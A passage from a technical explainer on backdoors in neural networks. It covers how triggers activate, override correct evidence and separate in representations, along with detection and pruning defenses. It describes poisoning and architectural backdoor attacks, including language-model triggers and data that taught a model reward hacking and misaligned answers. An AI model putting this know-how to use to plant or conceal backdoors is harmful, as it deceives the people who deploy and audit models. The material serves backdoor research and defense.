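The triggered examples in the training data also change the mean and standard deviation that batch normalization records for each channel. In the unit above, with 10% of examples triggered, the recorded mean would be 0.6 instead of 0, and the standard deviation about 2.1 instead of 1. Zheng and colleagues removed the channels whose recorded statistics differed most from those measured on clean images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rates of seven attacks to between 0.6% and 7%, and lowered clean accuracy by less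 than one percentage point each time. On Tiny ImageNet, a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass still succeeded 24% of the time, down from 81%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the clean and triggered groups lie closer together for this trigger.

Other architectures show a similar shift. *UNIT* (2024) examined the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most on triggered inputs and found that their activations were much higher on those inputs than on clean ones. Some difference is expected from choosing neurons this way, but a network without a backdoor showed none. *BadActs* (2024) describes neurons in text transformers whose activations leave their usual range when the trigger is present.

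### How close the gate is to opening

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tried to open the gate by changing the network instead of the input. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights $w$ by $1+\delta$ and its bias $\beta$ by $1+\xi$. The bias is the constant a neuron adds before its ReLU, which is $-b$ in the unit above. For each neuron, they searched for the $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ that, together with those of the other neurons, most increased the loss on clean images. In networks with batch normalization, they changed the normalization's scale and shift instead, because normalization can cancel changes to the weights and bias.

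One study compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a patch backdoor, and one with a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. For the same limit $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although none contained a trigger.

The patch attack had also enlarged the target class to 7,250 training images, compared with 4,750 for each other class, and this imbalance could have biased the errors. But a clean network trained on equally unbalanced data was about as stable as the ordinary clean network. A backdoor that left the classes equal in size also sent most errors to the target class.

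In the worked unit with $b=4$, increasing the input weights by 40% and reducing the threshold by 40% makes the unit active whenever $1.4z>2.4$, which happens on 4.3% of clean inputs, more than a thousand times as many as before. If four earlier layers also each amplify the signal by 40%, the share rises to about a third. These changes can't activate the unit when $z$ is negative, because multiplying a negative number by a positive one leaves it negative. For those inputs, the search has to alter earlier neurons enough to change the sign of $z$.

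Wu and Wang then used this sensitivity to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. They gave each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and chose the masks to solve

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\beta)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot\beta\big)\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean images and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by its own factor. The first term rewards accuracy in the pruned network. The second rewards accuracy after the most damaging changes allowed, so a neuron that is easy to exploit tends to lose its mask. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance.

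The procedure alternates between the two searches:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and start from random changes within the limit.
3. Move each change one step in the direction that increases the loss, and cut it back to the limit if necessary.
4. Adjust the masks to reduce the combined loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then remove every neuron whose mask has fallen below a cut-off.

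With $\epsilon=0.4$, $\alpha=0.2$, a cut-off of 0.2 and only 500 clean images, Wu and Wang reduced the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.6% to 1.2%, without retraining afterwards. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. When they chose the masks without the damaging changes, the attack survived unless they removed more than 5% of the neurons, and clean accuracy then also began to drop sharply.

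A limit of 40% is a large change, so they also tried 10%. For a blended trigger that had succeeded every time before pruning, the result depended on how thoroughly they searched for the damaging changes:

| Largest change allowed | Steps per search | Neurons removed, of 4,810 | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 159 | 65.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 259 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 1 | 233 | 0.5% |
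| 40% | 10 | 296 | 31.3% |

Changes of 10% are enough to reveal the backdoor neurons if the search is thorough. With large changes and a thorough search, so many ordinary neurons also become sensitive that the method no longer separates them well from the backdoor neurons.

The gate is close to opening only in the sense that the search can open it with coordinated changes to thousands of neurons, all chosen to cause errors. Ordinary images don't produce such changes. It's also unclear from the experiment whether the changes lower a threshold or disturb a cancellation, since the search can alter every neuron at once.

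In later tests, this method failed to remove some backdoors. After Zheng and colleagues applied it, a patch attack that shifts every class to the next one still succeeded 86% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a warping trigger succeeded 87% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. The gates in those networks may be harder to open, or the method's settings may not have suited those networks.

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of search to detect backdoors. Results varied a lot between repeated searches on the same network, which they suspected was due to the random starting point. To make detection more reliable, they also suppressed the final-layer features that the network needs for correct classification, which gives the backdoor's features more influence. To repair a network, they applied the changes found by the search and trained the altered network to give correct labels. These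 changes activate dormant units that ordinary fine-tuning can miss.

### Scrambled and reordered triggers in a language model

Inputs that nearly match the trigger are a more direct test of a gate. Kulumba and colleagues ran such tests on Gaperon-8B, the language model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. The model splits each of the phrase's three words into three tokens.

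They first put the nine tokens in random order, which breaks up the words but keeps every token. The model preferred French for the next token on 98% of prompts with the intact phrase and 12% with the scrambled tokens. The median gap between French and English logits was +5.5 with the phrase, −0.5 with scrambled tokens and −0.7 with no trigger tokens. Typical scrambled prompts were thus almost indistinguishable from clean ones, and some of the 12% may reflect ordinary variation between prompts.

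The gate stayed closed when all nine trigger tokens were present but scrambled, so it depends on their arrangement and not just their number. It appears to act early, because the attention heads that normally assemble the trigger's signal contributed almost nothing in that case.

The researchers then kept each word intact and changed only the order of the words.

| Word order | Trigger success rate |
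|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | 98.9% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% |

Five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, and even a complete reversal usually worked. The gate therefore depends much less on the order of the words than on the order of tokens within each word. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model first assembles each word and then adds the results, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The gate would then be a conjunction of words, although reordering them can't show whether two of the three would be enough.

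The backdoored model responds to more phrases than its makers planted. Training discourages the response to a variant of the trigger only if some examples pair that variant with an ordinary output.

### How clean examples teach the network when to stay silent

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) varied those examples directly. In one experiment, they took a small network that already recognized handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of digits from 0 to 4, all labelled 7, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the trigger.

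The network learned the wrong rule, responding mainly to the digit instead of the square. It classified 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even without the square, so the square hardly acted as a gate. When the researchers added the square to 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. In the training data, being a digit from 0 to 4 predicted the label 7 just as well as the square did.

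Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels stopped the network from calling those digits 7 when the square was absent. The backdoor also spread to 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never carried the square in training. The network now classified 60.5% of them as 7 with the square, compared with at most 0.3% without it. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s had no such effect, so the effect came from clean versions of the altered digits. The backdoor spread even though training length was fixed, which meant the network saw each altered image about 8 times instead of 38.

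A similar result was found in a language model. Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy, trained only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Transferring a behaviour through data that shows no visible trace of it is called subliminal learning. Replacing the 100,000 other lists with general instruction data produced no German.

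Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Let $u$ be the part of the behaviour that the network attributes to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and $v$ the part that it attributes to the trigger. Their result follows from choosing $u$ and $v$ to minimize

$$n_p(u+v-1)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The first term asks the task and trigger together to account for the behaviour. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalize departures from the original model, with $a$ much smaller than $c$ because the task fills most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name. The solution is

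$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},\qquad u=\frac{c}{a+q\,n_c}\,v$$

With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1500$, training without clean data gives $u=0.96$ and $v=0.03$. Nearly all of the behaviour attaches to the task, much as the digit network attached the label 7 to the digits themselves. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples closes the gate and strengthens the backdoor, giving $u=0.01$ and $v=0.76$. Attaching the behaviour to the task would now raise the loss on the clean examples, so training attaches it to the trigger instead.

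This model is a hypothesis, and it fails in at least one case. It predicts that without clean data, $v$ stays at about 0.03 or less, however many poisoned examples there are. But a smaller language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

From contrasting examples, a model also learns only the distinctions that those examples contain. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model exploiting flaws in how its work was graded, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples had an ordinary assistant prompt. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the data, the trained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the grading-script prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one. A prompt that resembled the grading-script prompt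 but was absent from training partly triggered the behavior, at a rate of 9.5%.

Training on near misses, which resemble triggered inputs but keep their normal outputs, can also help a backdoor stay silent on clean inputs. In the first experiment, half of the otherwise unaltered digits had a white square in the bottom left corner and a correct label, so the network couldn't treat every square as the trigger. The correctly labelled images bent in other ways in Nguyen and Tran's work served the same purpose. For language models, Clarke and colleagues point to earlier attacks that pair incomplete triggers with normal outputs, which teaches the network to activate the backdoor only when every part of the trigger is present.

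## How the trigger's signal overrides the correct evidence

A photograph of a dog with a trigger in the corner still shows a dog. When the gate opens, the backdoor's signal has to prevail over whatever evidence the network has for "dog". This is the override, and it could happen in three ways:

- Outvoting: the network computes the evidence for the correct class as usual, but the target class receives more.
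- Suppression: the network computes the correct evidence in its earlier layers, and the backdoor then weakens or erases it.
- Bypass: the network never computes the correct evidence, because the trigger's signal takes a separate route to the output.

A bypass in this sense needs a separate route, and the trigger must also displace the features that the ordinary layers use. A standard network runs every layer on every input, so those layers would otherwise still recognize the dog.

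| Kind of override | Rank of the correct class among the logits | Where a probe finds the correct class | Effect of cancelling the trigger's signal in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoting | Usually second, behind the target class | At the same depths as on clean inputs | The correct answer returns |
| Suppression | Often lower | Only before the suppression | The correct answer stays lost |
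| Bypass | Often lower | Nowhere after the trigger takes over | The correct answer stays lost |

The correct class's rank matters more than the size of its logit, because only differences between logits affect the prediction. Adding 10 to the target class's logit has the same effect as subtracting 10 from every other logit. Suppression of the correct class can therefore be distinguished from a boost to the target at the output only if the correct class's logit falls more than those of the other non-target classes.

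### The arithmetic of outvoting

The unit from the previous section, $\text{ReLU}(z+t-b)$, illustrates how a trigger's signal can outvote the correct evidence. With a threshold of $b=4$ and a trigger that contributes $t=6$, the unit is active on 97.7% of triggered inputs. Suppose it adds 10 times its output to the target class's logit, and the correct class starts with a lead of 8. The target class then wins only if the unit's output exceeds 0.8. The output on triggered inputs is $2+z$ when the unit is active, so the target class wins when $z$ is above −1.2, or 88% of the time. On another 9% of triggered inputs, the unit is active but its output is too small to change the answer.

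For a weight $w$ and a lead $D$, the target class wins when

$$z+t>b+\frac{D}{w}$$

The lead therefore effectively adds 0.8 to the threshold in this example. Doubling the weight reduces this addition to 0.4, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.4.

| Weight $w$ | Threshold $b$ | Output needed | Triggered inputs classified as the target | Clean inputs classified as the target |
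|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 88.5% | 0.00008% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 94.5% | 0.0005% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.2 | 96.4% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.8 | 98.6% | 0.007% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.4 | 99.5% | 0.03% |

With the threshold $b$ at 4, no weight can raise the attack success rate above 97.7%, because the unit stays inactive on the remaining triggered inputs. Lowering the threshold removes this limit but causes more false alarms. The correct class's lead also protects clean inputs. At $b=4$, about 0.003% of them activate the unit, but with a weight of 10, only about one in 40 of those activations is strong enough to change the prediction.

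If the trigger outvotes the correct evidence, the attack should fail most often on images that the network classifies most confidently. When the correct class's lead is 15 instead of 8, the attack succeeds 69% of the time, and when the lead is 4, it succeeds 94.5% of the time. The attack success rate can't identify the kind of override, because a trigger that suppressed half of the correct class's lead, from 8 to 4, would raise the rate exactly as much as one with twice the weight.

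### Triggers that survive other images

Trained backdoors can override the correct evidence by a much larger margin than this unit does. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested this by blending other pictures into triggered images. The added picture should disrupt the classifier's prediction on a clean image, but if the trigger dominates, the network should still predict the target class whichever picture is added.

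For each image, they drew 100 clean images at random, blended each with the original and recorded the network's class probabilities. They then computed the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $i$ for blend $n$. With ten classes, $H$ is 0 if the network assigns a probability of 1 to a single class for every blend, and 3.3 if it always assigns all ten classes equal probability.

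Several convolutional networks were each tested on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. For the CIFAR-10 network with a small trigger, the average entropy of clean images was about 1, while no triggered image exceeded 0.00000001. The two groups didn't overlap for larger triggers either, though the gap was much narrower when the trigger was a faint picture covering the whole image.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Lowest entropy of any clean image | Highest entropy of any triggered image |
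|---|---|---|
| Small pattern | 0.029 | 0.000000008 |
| Large pattern | 0.092 | 0.005 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 0.0035 | 0.0024 |

The separation was less complete for handwritten digits with a white square. A cut-off that wrongly rejected 1% of clean digits missed 1.85% of triggered ones.

The entropy measures confidence, so a network that confidently gave a different answer for every blend would also score near zero. But in Gao and colleagues' demonstration with three triggered digits, the network classified all 1,000 blends of each one as the target digit. The trigger's signal therefore outweighed both the original digit and the digit blended with it.

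It did so even though blending also dilutes the trigger. If a blend halved the trigger's contribution to the unit in the worked example, from 6 to 3, the unit would be active on only 16% of triggered inputs. The real detectors must have had a much wider margin or lost less of the trigger's signal in the blend.

This dominance fits all three kinds of override, but another of their experiments rules out a complete bypass in one network. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label triggered images as horses only if the images came from seven source classes, including automobiles. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. To treat automobiles and trucks so differently, the network must have extracted fairly detailed evidence about the original class while the trigger was present. However, this network was trained to make that distinction,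 which an ordinary backdoor doesn't need because it works on every class.

### One small change for every class

If the trigger's signal can outweigh the evidence for any class, the same small change should make the network classify images of every class as the target. Wang, Yao and colleagues used this property in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) to search for backdoors without knowing the trigger. They pictured the backdoor as an extra "trigger dimension" in the space of inputs. If the target class is "frog", an image of a dog may be far from the region that the network classifies as "frog" along the ordinary dimensions, but every image is close to that region along the trigger dimension.

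Their search looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pattern replaces the image:

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

The procedure treats each class in turn as the possible target:

1. Find the mask and pattern that send more than 99% of clean images to that class while keeping the sum of the mask's values as small as possible.
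2. Record this sum, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced.
3. After doing this for every class, compute the median of the sums and the median distance from it.
4. Divide each class's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance, and flag any class with an unusually small mask and a result above 2.

Suppose six classes need masks of 15, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 15, which becomes 22.2 when multiplied by the standard constant 1.4826. The first class is 80 pixels below the median, so it scores 80/22.2, or 3.6, and is probably the target.

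The method was tested on six backdoored networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. Each had a class that scored above 3, while no class in the matching clean networks reached 2. In two of the face networks, the attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons strongly, an attack known as TrojanNN.

| Network | Size of the attacker's trigger (pixels) | Size of the recovered trigger |
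|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, TrojanNN square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, TrojanNN watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

Each recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, so part of the original pattern, or a different and smaller one, was enough to override the correct evidence. In the TrojanNN networks, the recovered pattern appeared in a different part of the image from the original. But finding a small pattern that sends images to a class doesn't prove that an attacker planted a backdoor there. In the network that recognizes 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

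Wang and colleagues then selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity differed most between clean and triggered images. With the attacker's trigger, their average activation was 4 to 12 times as high as on clean images. The attack still worked when the researchers set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, so the selected neurons can produce the target class without the rest of the layer. But zeroing the other neurons also removed most of the evidence for the correct class, so this test doesn't show that the selected neurons could outweigh that evidence.

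Not every backdoor creates such a short path. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a small, fixed pattern miss triggers that change an image's style. No single patch reproduces such a trigger, but it may override the correct class just as reliably.

The length of the path also depends on how one measures distance. A patch can change a few pixels completely, while colour quantization changes many pixels slightly. In their study of vision transformers, for example, Karayalçin and colleagues searched separately for adversarial changes to each image that would make the network err, and allowed no pixel to change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

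In networks with a colour-quantization backdoor, five steps of this search caused 29% to 42% of initially clean CIFAR-100 images to be classified as the target class. For the other six triggers, the share was never above 8%. It would be about 1% if all the wrong classes were equally likely.

The activations suggest that the search found the backdoor in the colour-quantization networks. The researchers compared the change in the [CLS] token with the backdoor direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In the colour-quantization network trained with the trigger on 10% of its images, the average similarity at layer 6 was 0.80 for images that moved to the target class and 0.23 for the rest. In the matching network with a patch trigger, it was close to zero for both groups, so the images that reached the target class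 apparently did so without activating the trigger's representation.

The pattern varies by dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, the search sent 70% of clean images to the target class in a network trained with a sample-specific noise trigger in 10% of its images. It sent only 4% there in a network trained with the trigger in 5% of its images.

### Destroying the ordinary evidence

Another way to study the competition is to damage the network's ordinary abilities and see whether the backdoor survives. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned backdoored networks on a small set of clean images with deliberately wrong labels, moving each label to the next class. The networks stopped classifying clean images correctly, but the trigger still produced the target class. This happened across many attacks and several datasets and architectures, including a vision transformer.

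The backdoor can therefore work even when the network misclassifies ordinary images. A separate route for the trigger's signal would explain this, but the result doesn't prove that one exists. The extra training was gentle, so it may have left shared early filters intact and changed only how later layers assign features to classes. Backdoor units that are inactive on clean images would also have changed little, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning.

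### Whether the correct evidence survives

Karayalçin and colleagues also ran their adversarial search in the opposite direction, starting from triggered images. The search used 15 steps to push each image away from the target class, without aiming for any other class. If the correct class still has the second-highest score, many images should return to it.

Many did. The researchers report that between 20% and 50% of triggered CIFAR-100 images returned to their original class. The upper end of this range comes from TrojanNN, for which the main results give 35% to 48% but the counts in the appendix imply only 5% to 11%. Without TrojanNN, the appendix gives the following shares:

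| Dataset | Triggered images that returned to their original class | Share expected if all other classes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60–71% for most triggers, 31–54% for colour quantization | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18–33% | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14–17% where 1% or 5% of training images had the trigger | 0.5% |

The original class is thus far more likely to reappear than an arbitrary one, but this doesn't rule out suppression. The search changes the input, so every layer recomputes its output. If the change stops the network from detecting the trigger, it also stops any suppression the trigger would have caused, and the network can recognize the dog. A bypass would also allow this, because the dog is still in the image.

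The search does reverse the backdoor's signal in the activations. In the last layers, the change in the [CLS] token usually pointed strongly against the backdoor direction. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, with 10% of training images triggered, the average similarity at the last measured layer was −0.92 for images that returned to their original class and −0.89 for those that didn't. Reversing the signal is therefore not enough to restore the correct answer. The search may also have damaged the ordinary evidence, since its only objective was to leave the target class.

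Some of this reversal is unavoidable because, near the output, the backdoor direction largely represents a move towards the target class, and any image that leaves that class has to move the other way. Similarities in the middle layers are more informative. At layer 6, the average similarity for images that returned was −0.73 for a warping trigger but only −0.13 for the patch. For warping, the search had evidently reversed the trigger's signal well before the final classification.

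Subtracting the backdoor direction from activations inside the network is a better test of suppression, because the earlier layers don't run again. Karayalçin and colleagues did this at one selected layer in each of 33 networks where the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. Without the subtraction, the networks classified 2% of triggered images correctly. Subtracting the direction from the [CLS] token alone raised this to 21%, and from all tokens to 54%.

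They subtracted the same vector from every image, so it contained no information about whether a particular image showed a dog or a ship. At least for the images that recovered, that information must still have been present at the selected layer, which rules out complete erasure before that layer but not suppression after it. Later layers could also have rebuilt the evidence from the image tokens once the trigger's signal was gone. Repeating the subtraction just before the final classification, where no layers remain to rebuild the evidence, would separate outvoting from suppression much more clearly.

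These networks averaged 83% accuracy on clean images, so even subtracting the direction from all tokens left many images misclassified. The shortfall could be due to partial suppression, a poorly chosen subtraction strength, or damage the trigger did to the picture itself. Removing the direction from the weights restored more images, 65% on average. In Gaperon-8B, the language model with the Latin trigger, ordinary probes still labelled the triggered state English through most of the later layers, which also suggests that the original evidence can last almost to the output.

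### Bypasses built into the architecture

Architectural backdoors are the most extreme case of a separate route for the trigger's signal. The attacker changes the network's design instead of its training data or weights, adding a fixed path from the input to a later layer. This resembles the separate trigger detector that Gu and colleagues drew.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built such a path for image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). The path contributes almost nothing to the ordinary features when the trigger is absent and very large values when it is present. They trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and selected the best, which classified 80.2% of clean images correctly but only 10.0% of triggered ones, no better than guessing. Among networks without a backdoor, the figures were 81.4% and 77.8%.

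The backdoor survived when a user discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch on new data, because the path had no trainable weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, identifies this persistence as the main difference between architectural backdoors and those placed in data or weights. But the attacker in the 2022 study couldn't choose the target class, since what the later features represented depended on the user's training. One retrained face classifier identified everyone as Will Smith when the trigger was present.

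Although the trigger's signal takes a separate path, the ordinary layers still process the image, and their features are still present when the path adds its values. Those features are too small compared with the added values to affect the result. This literal bypass is therefore closer to outvoting the correct evidence than to preventing the network from computing it.

The path also has to stay almost inactive during training. If it is active on clean images, the trainable layers can learn to counteract it, for example by computing the same signal and subtracting it. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* by using detectors that have no effect on ordinary data. When they trained a backdoored and a clean network from the same random starting point, the weights were identical to the last bit.

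The trigger's signal can take three kinds of route through a backdoored network. A separate path doesn't overlap with the network's own computations, a shared path runs through them, and an interleaved path runs through some and skips others. In some designs, the signal is then added to the output or to the features before it. In another, the detector multiplies the ordinary output by zero, suppressing it at the last step. In others, the trigger destroys the input before the ordinary layers can use it, so the correct evidence never forms.

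These mechanisms were designed rather than learned through training, so they show what is possible, not what a poisoned dataset usually produces. All 12 types that Langford and colleagues tested had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy. Networks can therefore override the correct evidence in quite different ways and still have the same attack success rate and clean accuracy, the two measures that researchers usually report.

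## Whether triggered inputs form a separate group in the network's final representation

A backdoored network can classify both a triggered photograph of a dog and an ordinary photograph of a frog as "frog". It may still represent them quite differently just before the final classification. Many methods for cleaning training data rely on this difference.

A classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, maps an image $x$ to a representation $h(x)$, and the final layer computes the logits as $Wh(x)+b$. Some of the training images labeled with the target class are clean, and others are triggered. Latent separability means that the representations of these two kinds form distinct groups, which a defender could find without knowing which images are triggered. The images in any other class should form only one group.

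The question is whether triggered inputs are separate from clean images of the target class. Comparing a triggered image of a dog with a clean image of a dog doesn't answer it, because the network gives the two different labels, so they always differ near the output.

A common measure of separation is the silhouette score. If $a$ is an image's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, its score is

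$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average over all images is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

Separation into distinct groups is a stronger property than having a unit that responds to the trigger or a probe that can find it. Suppose a representation has 512 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises one of them by 6. A cut-off of 3 on that unit sorts 99.9% of the images correctly, and a probe trained on labelled examples could do the same. But two triggered images, or two clean ones, are about 32.0 apart on average, while a triggered image and a clean one are about 32.6 apart. The silhouette score is 0.02, so distances give a clustering method almost no information about which images contain the trigger.

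In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a probe trained with labels perfectly separated triggered inputs from clean ones in language models that reason through hidden states instead of words. It still did so after a training penalty had shrunk the distance between them sixteenfold. The paper also proves that a working backdoor always leaves at least one triggered and one clean input on opposite sides of some linear boundary. But that boundary separates inputs that receive different answers, so the proof doesn't cover clean inputs for which the attacker's answer is correct.

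### Why separation is likely but not necessary

The usual argument that triggered inputs form a separate group is that they get the same label as clean inputs for different reasons. Suppose the trigger makes a network label dogs as frogs. A clean image of a frog has frog features, while a triggered image of a dog has dog features plus the trigger. If the trigger overrides the dog features only in the final layer, those features are still present in the representation that layer receives, and clean images of frogs lack them.

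*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) offers two complementary explanations for why triggered and clean images separate. The network may learn an excessively strong trigger signal because that signal has to outweigh all the other features. It may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with its main task, so nothing draws the representations of triggered and clean images together.

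The final layer doesn't need the separation, however. Consider a network with a two-number representation that answers "frog" when $h_1+h_2>4$ and "dog" otherwise.

| Image | Separate groups | Mixed groups | $h_1+h_2-4$ in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −4 |
| Clean frog | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | 4 |
| Triggered dog | (0, 8) | (8, 0) | 4 |

In the separate arrangement, the second number detects the trigger, whereas in the mixed one, earlier layers have already turned the trigger into ordinary evidence for "frog". Both give the same predictions with the same confidence, so the training loss, which depends only on the logits, is the same for both. In a larger network with 512 numbers and ten classes, the representation can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Whether the groups separate therefore depends on which arrangement training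 happens to produce.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used the expected separation to find triggered examples in training data:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it, record the activations of the last hidden layer and sort them by class.
3. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
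4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means. This method places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of triggered examples.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits clean classes. Size is one clue because clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a triggered group is often much smaller. A more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it classifies the examples left out. Chen and colleagues divided the number of these examples that the new network assigned to their given label by the number it assigned to the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for triggered clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

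On handwritten digits with 10% of each class triggered, clustering the network's final representations separated triggered from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way was only 58.6% accurate, so most of the separation came from the network. The method also separated triggered from clean examples perfectly for traffic signs and film reviews.

Chen and colleagues then made the task harder by merging 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and adding triggered 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The clusters were still 99.9% correct. Their explanation is that classifying clean digits requires the network to separate 4s from 7s, but not 7s from 8s, which share a label. Consistent with this, the triggered digits lay close to clean digits of their original classes.

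Silhouette scores were less reliable. They ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for classes with triggered examples and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without triggered examples, even though clustering found every triggered sign in it. These scores describe the clusters k-means found, whereas later studies usually score the true groups, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

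### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction that separates the groups. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the average representation $\bar h$ and subtract it from every example's representation $h_i$.
2. Find the top singular direction $v$, the direction of length one along which the centred representations vary most.
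3. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared projection onto that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of triggered examples the defender expects.

The defender then retrains the network from scratch on what remains.

In the separate arrangement above, nine clean frogs at (8, 0) and one triggered dog at (0, 8) have an average of (7.2, 0.8) and a top direction of $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Each frog scores 1.28 and the dog scores 103.68, so the method removes the dog first.

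Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class that is triggered, which must be below one half. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two groups' average representations, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off on the score leaves less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the triggered ones below it.

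The proof rests on how the two groups combine. The covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction, is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{triggered}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The first two terms together add at most $\sigma^2$ to the variance in any direction. Along the gap between the groups, the last term adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, which is more than $3\sigma^2$ under the condition. The direction of greatest variance must therefore lie mostly along the gap.

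With $\sigma=1$, the condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7 apart if 10% of the class is triggered and 24.5 apart if 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also succeed with smaller gaps. Even when the condition is met, the method can still produce almost 90 false alarms and almost 10 misses in a class of 900 clean and 100 triggered images.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with small triggers, such as a single pixel or an X. They took representations from the second-to-last residual block, slightly before the penultimate layer, because it gave the best results on average. In two examples, adding triggered images to a class raised the largest singular value of its representations by 35% and 85%, but the second largest by only 8% and 16%. This is expected if most of the new variation lies along one direction.

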